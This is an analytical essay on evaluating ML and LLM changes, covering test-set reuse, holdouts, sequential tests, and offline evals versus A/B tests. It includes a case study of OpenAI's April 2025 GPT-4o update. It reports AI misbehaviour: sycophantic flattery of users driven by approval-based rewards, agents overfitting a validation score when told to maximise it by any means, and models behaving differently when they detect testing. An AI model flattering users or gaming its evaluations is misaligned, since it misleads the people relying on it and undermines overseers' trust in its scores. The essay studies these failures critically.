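The bounds on reuse hold for any engineer, even one trying to exploit the test set. There is good evidence that ordinary developers do far less damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review two large studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. In the other,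 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting.

Similarity between models may partly explain this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that a test set can be reused more times when the models tested on it make largely the same predictions, because there are fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automatic tuning, found that selecting on a reused validation set did no harm in about 60 percent of runs.

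Bertran and colleagues tested this on AI research agents built on Claude Opus. The agents developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, such as classifying images, and had each version scored on the same validation data. The models' scores on data the agents never saw closely followed their validation scores. The researchers then told the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks, which suggests that they had made little use of the exact scores.

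The researchers could also make the agents overfit. When they gave the agents the actual validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10 percent better on the validation data than on unseen data.

This is reassuring for teams with large test sets, since the validation sets in that study had at least 5,000 examples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so scores on 200 cases are about five times as noisy as scores on 5,000. With only 200 cases, an engineer who picks the best of many candidates is much more likely to pick one that scored well by chance.

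Reusing test cases appears riskier with small suites. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small Qwen 2.5 models revise their own prompts for maths problems and kept every revision that scored higher on the same 40 cases. The starting prompt contained one bad instruction, so one revision could bring a large, real gain. On 120 fresh problems, 30 to 42 percent of the kept revisions brought no improvement. In another experiment, where no large gain was available and the models answered with some randomness, the same rule kept 13 to 21 useless or harmful revisions per run.

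In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied automatic changes to an agent's *harness*, the prompts, tools and control code around the model. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When they searched for better harnesses and ran the final test on the same tasks, the average success rate of three models rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. When they searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness using ten more and tested it on the other 34, the average was 63.2 percent both before and after. They conclude that the search overfits. It may, but a 34-task test is too small to distinguish a two-point gain from none, since each task is worth about three points.

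### Holdouts and fresh cases

The usual protection is a *holdout set*, a group of cases that nobody uses while developing the candidate. Engineers can read and rerun the development cases freely, and the gate runs on the holdout. *HarnessCompass* (2026), another method for improving harnesses automatically, searches on 50 software tasks and tests on 450 others. It makes sense to put most of the cases in the holdout, since a few dozen can be enough to suggest improvements but not to measure them.

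Many teams have too few cases for this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving agents whose largest suite had 100 cases, with 81 for development and 19 held out. After one round of changes, the development score rose by 11.1 points and the holdout score by 10.5, which the paper presents as its only defensible evidence of general improvement. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. The system's other holdouts had four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout.

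Held-out cases can also share the flaws of the rest of the suite. *Bad Genius* (2026) examines shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark, including its held-out tasks, because of how its makers set it up. For example, if every undeserved refund request in the retailer's suite mentioned a lawyer, a prompt that refused anyone mentioning a lawyer would do well on the held-out cases too. New cases from live traffic would expose the shortcut.

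A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each release decision reveals something about it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into development data after each round. Renggli and colleagues do the same when their alarm goes off. They also offer a setting in which the team replaces the test set as soon as a candidate passes. Every earlier candidate must then have failed, so only one sequence of results can precede each attempt, and 2,536 cases are enough for up to 32 attempts. This setting suits a gate that few candidates pass, because the team needs new cases after every pass.

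### Telling developers less

A team can also reuse a holdout more times by limiting what it reports about the holdout scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that returns the development score if it is close to the holdout score, and otherwise returns the holdout score with random noise added.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter limits for systems that improve themselves. Its method, REUSE, returns only which candidate, if any, it promoted. Like ease.ml/ci, REUSE divides the permitted error among all the histories that could occur, but it gives larger shares to early rounds, when large gains are often available.

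In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types in each of 200 rounds, and every method reused the same 2,000 cases. Sun and colleagues repeated this 30 times and checked the promoted changes on 50,000 other examples:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
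| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Error divided equally over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE avoided false promotions without losing accuracy, whereas dividing the error equally made the test so strict that it missed most real gains. The top row also supports the sceptics, because although about a fifth of its promotions were false, its final classifier was as good as REUSE's and the reused cases overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points. False promotions matter more in a live product, where each one brings the work and risk of a release for no benefit.

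Limiting the feedback developers receive conflicts with the need to score slices separately. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria on which developers receive feedback, until it reaches a general limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models. With feedback on separate tasks, the attack produced a false winner in 95 percent of trials on average, compared with 49 percent when the only feedback was new records in the overall score. Ordinary teams don't behave like this, and the paper leaves open how often normal development runs into the problem. A sensible compromise is to show engineers every slice of the development cases, and to check the holdout slices without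 revealing their scores.

### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of cases can be wasteful, since the first 50 may be enough to show that a candidate is terrible. But a team that checks an ordinary significance test as results arrive, and stops when p falls below 0.05, will get too many false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 percent.

A *sequential test* allows repeated checks. The one in PACE works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and, like the sign test, uses only lost and gained cases. Each gained case multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each lost case halves it. PACE accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5 percent chance of ever happening if the candidate is no better than the baseline. To detect regressions, a gate could reverse the bet, so that lost cases raise the stake and gained cases halve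 it, and reject the candidate at 20.

Eight gains in a row are enough to reach 20, or ten gains if there is one loss. An ordinary two-sided sign test needs only six gains without a loss. PACE needs two more because it allows stopping at any time. In ZayxShawn's main experiment, PACE accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations than a rule that keeps every higher score. But that improvement was over 50 points. On a suite of 40 cases, eight gains without a loss amount to 20 points, so PACE would miss most ordinary improvements. Its guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so it allows up to ten false acceptances on average across 200 useless candidates.

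Sequential tests save the most runs when the difference is large. Bhardwaj reports a 78 percent reduction in runs for agents. For close comparisons, they can need more cases than a fixed test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a sequential test on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions needs 2.15 times as many cases for the same power. The cases should also run in random order, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) requires for its own stopping rules. If the retailer's suite began with all 120 order-status questions, a test that stopped early could approve the shorter prompt before running any refund questions.

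## When offline results can replace an experiment with users: Spotify's analysis

With enough cases, a team can be confident that a candidate scores two points higher than the baseline without knowing whether customers will be any better off. An A/B test can measure that, but may take weeks. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a November 2026 post for Spotify, Schultzberg considers when a team could skip the A/B test and still keep the risk of harming users low. The calculations are in a separate paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026).

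### What the team needs to know

The team estimates how likely the candidate is to make things worse for users, given the measured change in offline score. "Worse" means worse on one outcome that an A/B test could measure. For a support assistant, that might be the share of problems it resolves without passing the customer to a person or having the customer come back within seven days. The team also decides how much of this risk to accept, for example 10 percent.

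Checking an LLM judge against people, as Airbnb does, doesn't answer this question. The judge and the people might agree that a candidate's replies are more thorough, but customers might solve no more problems than before because the old replies were thorough enough. Drug trials have the same problem. A blood test may predict which patients will live longer, but a drug that improves the test result may not lengthen anyone's life.

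The team therefore needs a record of past changes that had both an offline result and an A/B test, to check whether users' results also improved when a change raised the offline score. Each change is one data point, however many replies or users went into it.

### Why a strong link can look weak

Schultzberg's example is an imaginary support assistant with 200 past changes. Their true effects vary, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the offline score and 0.3 points on the resolution rate. The team sees only estimates of these effects. The offline estimates have a standard error of 1 point because the suite is limited, and the A/B estimates have one of 0.3 points because the number of users is limited. Squaring these figures gives variances, which add up:

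| | Variance of true effects | Variance from noise | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A/B test | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Half the variation in the A/B results is chance. The two kinds of error are independent, so on average they don't affect the *covariance*, a measure of how far the offline and online effects move together, which is about 0.465 here. The share of variation in user results that the offline score explains is the squared correlation:

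R² = covariance² / (offline variance × online variance)

R² is 0.465²/(5 × 0.18), or 24 percent, with the observed variances, and 0.465²/(4 × 0.09), or 60 percent, with the true variances. A team that calculated the correlation directly from its 200 changes would badly underrate its evals.

To correct the estimate, the team subtracts the average squared standard error from each observed variance. This is the same as dividing by two *reliabilities*, the shares of observed variance that are real:

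true R² = observed R² / (offline reliability × online reliability)

Here the reliabilities are 4/5 and 0.09/0.18, so the result is 0.24/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60.

The correction removes most of the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Schultzberg's simulations used 200 changes, a true R² of 50 percent, and as much noise as real variation in each measure. The uncorrected estimate was 37 points too low on average. The corrected estimate was 3 points too high on average, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 17 points.

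### From the link to a decision

If the effects follow a normal distribution, the team can calculate the chance of harm for any offline result. In the example, the average change raises the offline score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05. Putting those numbers into Schultzberg's formula gives:

| Measured change in offline score | Predicted change in resolution rate | Chance that users are worse off | Decision at 10% risk |
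|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Drop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | A/B test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact limits are +2.94 points for shipping and −3.02 for dropping. Even with an R² of 60 percent, the team could ship only 14 percent of its changes and drop 6 percent without an A/B test. The other 80 percent would still need one. The team could ship 27 percent of changes on offline evidence if R² were 90 percent, and about 3 percent if it were 30 percent.

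Without the correction, the team would mistake noise in its old A/B tests for real unpredictability in how changes affect users. With the same numbers, its shipping threshold would rise from 2.94 points to about 5.1, and it would ship 2 percent of changes instead of 14 percent.

But no correction can remove the noise in the new candidate's own offline score. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,000 cases if the candidate changes the result on a tenth of them. With the 200 cases in the retailer's suite, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and the threshold would rise to 5.9 points.

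The threshold also depends on what counts as harm. A team switching to a cheaper model might accept a loss of up to 0.3 points in the resolution rate. The shipping threshold would then fall to about −0.3 points, and nearly two-thirds of changes would pass. This assumes that offline results relate to results with users in the same way for cheaper models as for the changes in the log.

### Assumptions that can fail

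The post's most demanding assumption is that all past changes, and the next one, are of the same kind. Real logs mix prompt edits, retrieval changes and new models. Suppose new models tend to raise both the offline score and users' results, while prompt edits tend to lower both. A line fitted to the whole log will then look convincing even if the offline score doesn't predict users' results within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero within each group and 81 percent in the combined log. Defining the groups before looking at the data avoids this problem but leaves fewer past changes in each group.

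The normal distribution is a safer assumption unless the log contains an unnoticed group of changes that behave differently. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker link than the rest, and 26 percent of the changes that passed the gate harmed users, against a limit of 10 percent. The model also assumes that every extra offline point is equally valuable, which stops being true once replies are so good that customers don't notice further improvement.

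The post also assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, have a known size and are independent. Understating the standard errors makes the gate too cautious. Having the judge score the same conversations that the A/B test measures is more dangerous, because a lucky sample can then raise both results. When the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, R² appeared to be 98 percent instead of 60 percent.

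Finally, the judge has to be equally accurate on both versions. Suppose 63 percent of the baseline's replies are good and 65 percent of the candidate's. The judge wrongly passes 5 percent of bad replies from either version. It passes 90 percent of the baseline's good replies, but only 87 percent of the candidate's, because their style is unfamiliar. The baseline then scores 58.55 percent and the candidate 58.30, so a real gain of two points looks like a small loss. People have to label replies from both versions to find this bias.

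These conditions can all hold when the team builds the gate and fail later. The product gains features, new customers bring different problems, or a provider updates the model behind the judge. Engineers may also learn what the judge scores highly. The team can miss the damage because it no longer collects user results for the changes that the gate lets it ship without an A/B test.

Schultzberg simulated a break in which further offline gains above two points began to make users' results worse. Harmful changes rose to 31 percent of those shipped, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. The remedy is an *audit*, an A/B test on a random selection of the changes that the gate would otherwise ship without one. Auditing 40 percent of them detected the break in 96 percent of runs. It also requires more experiments, so the team in the example would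 ship only about 8 percent of its changes without one.

### The case for skipping A/B tests, and the case against

For a small company, the best argument for relying on offline results is that it has too little traffic for an experiment with users. If a support assistant resolves about half of its conversations, detecting a change of 0.3 percentage points takes roughly 440,000 conversations with each version, at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. At 2,000 conversations a day, testing two versions would take more than a year. Larger companies have limits too. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how an A/B result at Meta takes seven days and teams compete for a limited number of slots.

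An A/B test also exposes users to any flaws in the candidate, and its result can be wrong. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that A/B tests can choose the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline comparison does. The offline comparison runs both algorithms on the same data, so some of the error cancels out, as it does when a team pairs its test cases. A favourable A/B result can also mislead a team about a harmful update, as happened at OpenAI with GPT-4o.

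The argument against replacing experiments with offline results is that offline suites miss some effects on users. Spotify's May 2026 post *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to protect secondary measures such as crash rates, session length and retention. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems. Some of the rollbacks may be false alarms, but a suite that scores replies cannot detect that people are using the app less.

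Offline tests also usually start each conversation without any user history. Wang (2025) points out in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that the same question can get a markedly different answer when the model draws on the user's history. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave differently than it would with real users.

Some decisions depend on whether a feature helps users, rather than on the quality of its replies. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that explains why it recommends a title to watch. An LLM judge could check whether the explanations met a standard, but not whether they helped users. A five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members found that explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2 percent.

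### What happened when companies compared the two

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 2 percent. The shipping threshold was 134 points, above the largest possible gain of 100, so every headline needed an A/B test. The weak relationship between clarity and clicks is unsurprising, because a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The example shows that the gate prevents shipping on offline results alone when the offline score measures the wrong thing.

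The most favourable report comes from the digital bank Nubank. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions with lower offline failure rates had more satisfied customers. The best two cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline gains predict results in production, but they give no correlation coefficient. Later versions also gained new abilities, such as sending a replacement card, which would improve both scores.

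Nubank had also used the offline scores to remove weak versions before testing any on customers, which biases the remaining log. Schultzberg shows that the noise correction can then be too large, making a true R² of 60 percent appear to be 100 percent.

Nubank's other agents show why a team can't assume that the relationship between offline results and user satisfaction in one product will hold in another. The debt agent's offline failures fell by only 3.5 points, yet its satisfaction score rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 11 and 15 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. The evals differed between agents, so a one-point change in offline results wasn't comparable from one agent to another.

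The evidence from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code edits as developers type, is less encouraging. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, ran full A/B tests on 20 candidates and stopped four others early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. They compared the results with scores on five offline benchmarks. None of the links they report was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Candidates with higher scores on one benchmark had more accepted suggestions but also more dismissed ones, perhaps because those candidates made more suggestions.

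The benchmarks may still be useful. Gong and colleagues analysed two phases of development separately, which left at most ten experiments for each link. With as much noise as in Schultzberg's example, a true R² of 60 percent would appear as a correlation of about 0.49, and ten experiments are too few to distinguish that from zero.

Offline and online results diverged in another way for the model that GitHub eventually released. It beat its predecessor on all three offline code-completion tests, but in an A/B test developers dismissed 12 percent more suggestions and kept about 13 percent fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds. The offline tests compared it with the predecessor alone, but users had been getting the predecessor together with a separate completion model. With four changes to the editor, the new model no longer caused a significant loss of kept text, and dismissals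 fell to 10 percent below the baseline. An offline test of the model alone could not have measured the effect of those changes.

Meta has the largest set of comparisons, 489 from 27 experiments. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would return within six hours. They then adjusted its scores to fit past A/B results on engagement, froze the formula, and tested it on 113 later comparisons:

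| Score | Predicted a clear rise or fall | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 |
| Adjusted score | 75 | 58 | 0 |

For the other 17 predictions from the adjusted score, the A/B test found no significant effect. Most of the improvement came from including in the formula whether the candidate used a more capable or less capable class of model than the baseline. When both used the same class, as they would after a prompt edit, the adjusted score was barely better than the classifier alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The outcome measure is also open to question, because people may return to an assistant when its first answer failed.

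In smaller comparisons, offline and online results mostly change in the same direction. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), versions with higher relevance scores also got more clicks and conversions, though the link was weaker for models trained on engagement. In *SkillChain* (2026), a one-week A/B test confirmed a judge's finding that a shopping assistant had improved. However, people saw a clear improvement on open-ended requests, where the judge's evaluation had shown almost none.

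### What each method can decide

Offline evaluation is enough to reject a candidate that pays refunds to the wrong person or fails most questions in a slice, without testing it on customers. Teams can also use it to choose which candidates to A/B test, as Meta does with its score, and to find faults that an average over users hides. GitHub keeps a set of 19 cases for problems such as duplicated code, even though scores on it barely correlate with the A/B results.

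To approve a release on offline results alone, a team needs a large gain, continuing audits and a long log of comparable changes. In Schultzberg's simulations, a gate built from 100 past changes exceeded its risk limit 20 percent of the time, and one built from 400 did so 6 percent of the time. GitHub had 20 completed experiments and Nubank had ten new versions of its card-delivery agent, both well short of 100. A team can start building such a log by saving the offline score, the A/B result and both standard errors for every change it tests.

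An A/B test can show whether users benefit on the outcomes it measures, whether a change damages something that no eval covers, and whether a feature is worth having. It is poor at detecting rare, serious failures. If an assistant reveals private data in one conversation out of 10,000, a test on 20,000 conversations would typically contain two such cases, too few to noticeably change any average. A gate that blocks a release over a single leak, like the one Zeloni and colleagues use, is more useful for catching these failures, but only if someone has written a test case that triggers the leak.

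## The GPT-4o update that passed its evaluations

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, but OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the rollout began. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous for people seeking advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is the fullest account of the review and the decision to launch.

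### What could stop a launch

OpenAI put every candidate through several kinds of review. A *blocking* evaluation stops a launch if the candidate fails it. A *tracking* evaluation shows whether models are improving over time, but a bad result doesn't stop a launch.

| Review step | What it covered | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Stand-in for usefulness to users |
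| Expert spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in conversation | Advice, which OpenAI overruled in April |
| Safety evaluations of misuse | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | Invented facts, misleading answers | Mostly tracking |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Evidence that decided the April launch |

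The blocking tests dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, which harms people who use the model in good faith. However, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback.

OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't part of the release process. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

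### How good changes combined badly

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

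Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes three points off a flattering reply and four new signals each add one. Each new signal would pass a separate test, because a flattering reply would still lose two points and training would discourage flattery. With all four added, the same reply would gain a point, and training would encourage flattery.

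OpenAI applied the usual remedy of evaluating the combined model, but it didn't help because the suite had no test for the behaviour that had changed. Finding the cause afterwards is also slow. Engineers can test a prompt by deleting one line at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026, but removing a reward signal means retraining the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams eventually blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked.

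### From the A/B test to the rollback

Engineers had built many versions of the update and chosen the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it validated users too readily and pushed too hard to keep them talking.

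The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the experts had doubts before the launch, and OpenAI went ahead because users in the test had liked the model.

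- *Thursday, April 24:* OpenAI starts the rollout.
- *Friday, April 25:* The rollout is complete.
- *Sunday, April 27:* After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model's behaviour isn't acceptable. Late that night, it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- *Monday, April 28:* OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the update's flattery, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because the A/B test was already a small release and its numbers looked good. The flattery was obvious in the replies. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Reading a sample of conversations from the A/B test, as Airbnb's teams read the outputs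 of a prototype, might have revealed the problem before launch.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A gate that only compared HH with GG would therefore have understated how sycophantic HH was, so it would also have needed an absolute limit on sycophancy.

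The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It doesn't compare versions, and HH was in use for only a few days, so these cases don't measure the harm this update did.

### Should the experts' doubts have stopped it?

The best argument for launching is that vague impressions raise many false alarms. People who have spent months with one version will notice any change in tone, even a harmless one. Suppose one update in ten is too sycophantic, and testers object to 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 sycophantic ones and 27 harmless ones. A team that rejected all 35 would lose more than three harmless updates for every sycophantic one it stopped.

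These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. The doubts about HH became famous because the launch failed. Testers may have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, and only a log of past objections and their outcomes would show how often this happened.

The case against launching is that the good scores were no reason to dismiss the testers' objection. The offline suite didn't measure sycophancy, so HH could have scored just as well with the fault as without it. The A/B result was even less reassuring, because people often like flattery. If 60 percent of harmless updates and 90 percent of sycophantic ones win their A/B tests, about 16 of the 27 harmless updates and 7 of the 8 sycophantic ones would win. A favourable A/B result would then raise the chance that an update testers object to is sycophantic from 23 to 31 percent.

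In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be letting evals and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. That is right about this launch, but giving testers a general veto would bring back the false alarms. OpenAI treated the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, when it could have spent a few days finding out what the testers had noticed. When experts dislike a model that scores well, either they are wrong or the scores leave something out, and testing a few dozen new cases can often show which.

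For example, a tester could ask the model to assess the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. Running this test on both HH and GG would show how much more generous each was to the user. A short delay is better than releasing a doubtful model to 500 million people.

### Why approval was a poor check

The new reward signal made the model more likely to write replies that earn a thumbs-up. The A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences between replies shown side by side. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of such comparisons by users. So the test measured much of what the training had already optimised, and a model that had learned to please people without helping them would have scored as an improvement. Using different people for the test didn't fix this, since they were just as likely to enjoy praise.

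Users also give approval before they can tell whether a response helped them. If ChatGPT praises someone's plan to quit a job, they can press thumbs-up immediately but may not learn for months whether the plan was any good. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Daily return rates have a similar weakness, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

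A release gate based on user approval could also reject a model for becoming more honest. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. An independent check would use something the training doesn't reward, such as the opinion of raters with no stake in the conversation, or what users think of the advice some weeks later.

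### Rules that would have held the release

OpenAI could have required that, before any launch, each important behaviour in the Model Spec have an evaluation or a named person who had checked it. Zeloni and colleagues' gate works this way when it returns "not evaluable" instead of promoting a candidate. The rule would have held back HH even if nobody had felt uneasy about it. Stricter thresholds on the existing scores wouldn't have helped, because HH did well on them. The rule would take work to maintain, since the Model Spec covers many behaviours, and a badly designed sycophancy test might still have passed HH.

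Another possible rule is that if an expert objects to something no evaluation covers, the launch waits until the team has tested both versions for it or a named person has written down why the objection is mistaken. If the tone team was already discussing sycophancy, as three employees told the New York Times, this rule would have led to a sycophancy test almost at once. If the testers only felt that something was off, the rule would have to cover vague objections too, and someone would first have to read conversations to find the cause.

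### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced a long list of changes after the rollback:

- It would approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality could all block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its offline evals and A/B tests.
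- Spot checks would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the April decision most directly, but OpenAI didn't specify how much worse a model's behaviour would have to get to block a launch.

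The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

### Does behaviour block launches now?

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o, includes a sycophancy score, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 (64 percent lower) and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. This was a better use of A/B testing than in April because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of replies.

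However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, the model may have partly learned to avoid what that grader penalises. Human ratings of a sample of the replies would show how much of the improvement was real.

The system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still measure it internally. They report on mental health instead. OpenAI created new evaluation sets for an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, as part of a project with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI now tests how models respond to signs of delusion or mania, and whether they encourage emotional dependence. These tests cover some of the most serious harms an overly agreeable model can cause, but a model could pass both and still be sycophantic in other ways,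 such as praising a bad business plan.

Worse results on the new tests haven't always stopped a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model, noted that it still did better than the August version, and said the company would investigate further.

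OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a larger regression. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 percent with the previous default model to 90.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was statistically significant, and it meant that the share of unacceptable replies had tripled. OpenAI launched the model anyway. It said its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

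That decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulations are deliberately difficult and don't represent normal traffic, and the online experiments measured bad replies instead of approval. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the 85.2 percent scored by the default model from May. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such replies are too rare for small A/B tests to measure precisely, so a small test that finds no increase is weak grounds for dismissing a significant offline regression.

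The clearest sign of a new gate is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes alignment evaluations that Astra models must pass before employees can use them widely as coding agents. This gate controls internal use, and the card's alignment tests mostly concern whether a model circumvents restrictions or deceives people. Astra also improved on its predecessor in the simulations of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, so its launch doesn't show whether a worse result in those areas would have stopped the release.

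System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so they would omit any candidate that OpenAI held back because of how it behaved. Better evidence would be a published account of a launch that OpenAI stopped or delayed because of a model's behaviour, even though users in the A/B test preferred that model.

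## Claude Code's quality regressions in spring 2026

When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026, the company took more than six weeks to find and undo the causes, whereas OpenAI had recognised within days that its GPT-4o update was a mistake. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, while the models themselves stayed the same.

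| Change | Live | Purpose | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Slightly lower intelligence, much faster |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumes an idle session | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | No fault found |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy replies | No regression found |

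### A trade-off that users rejected

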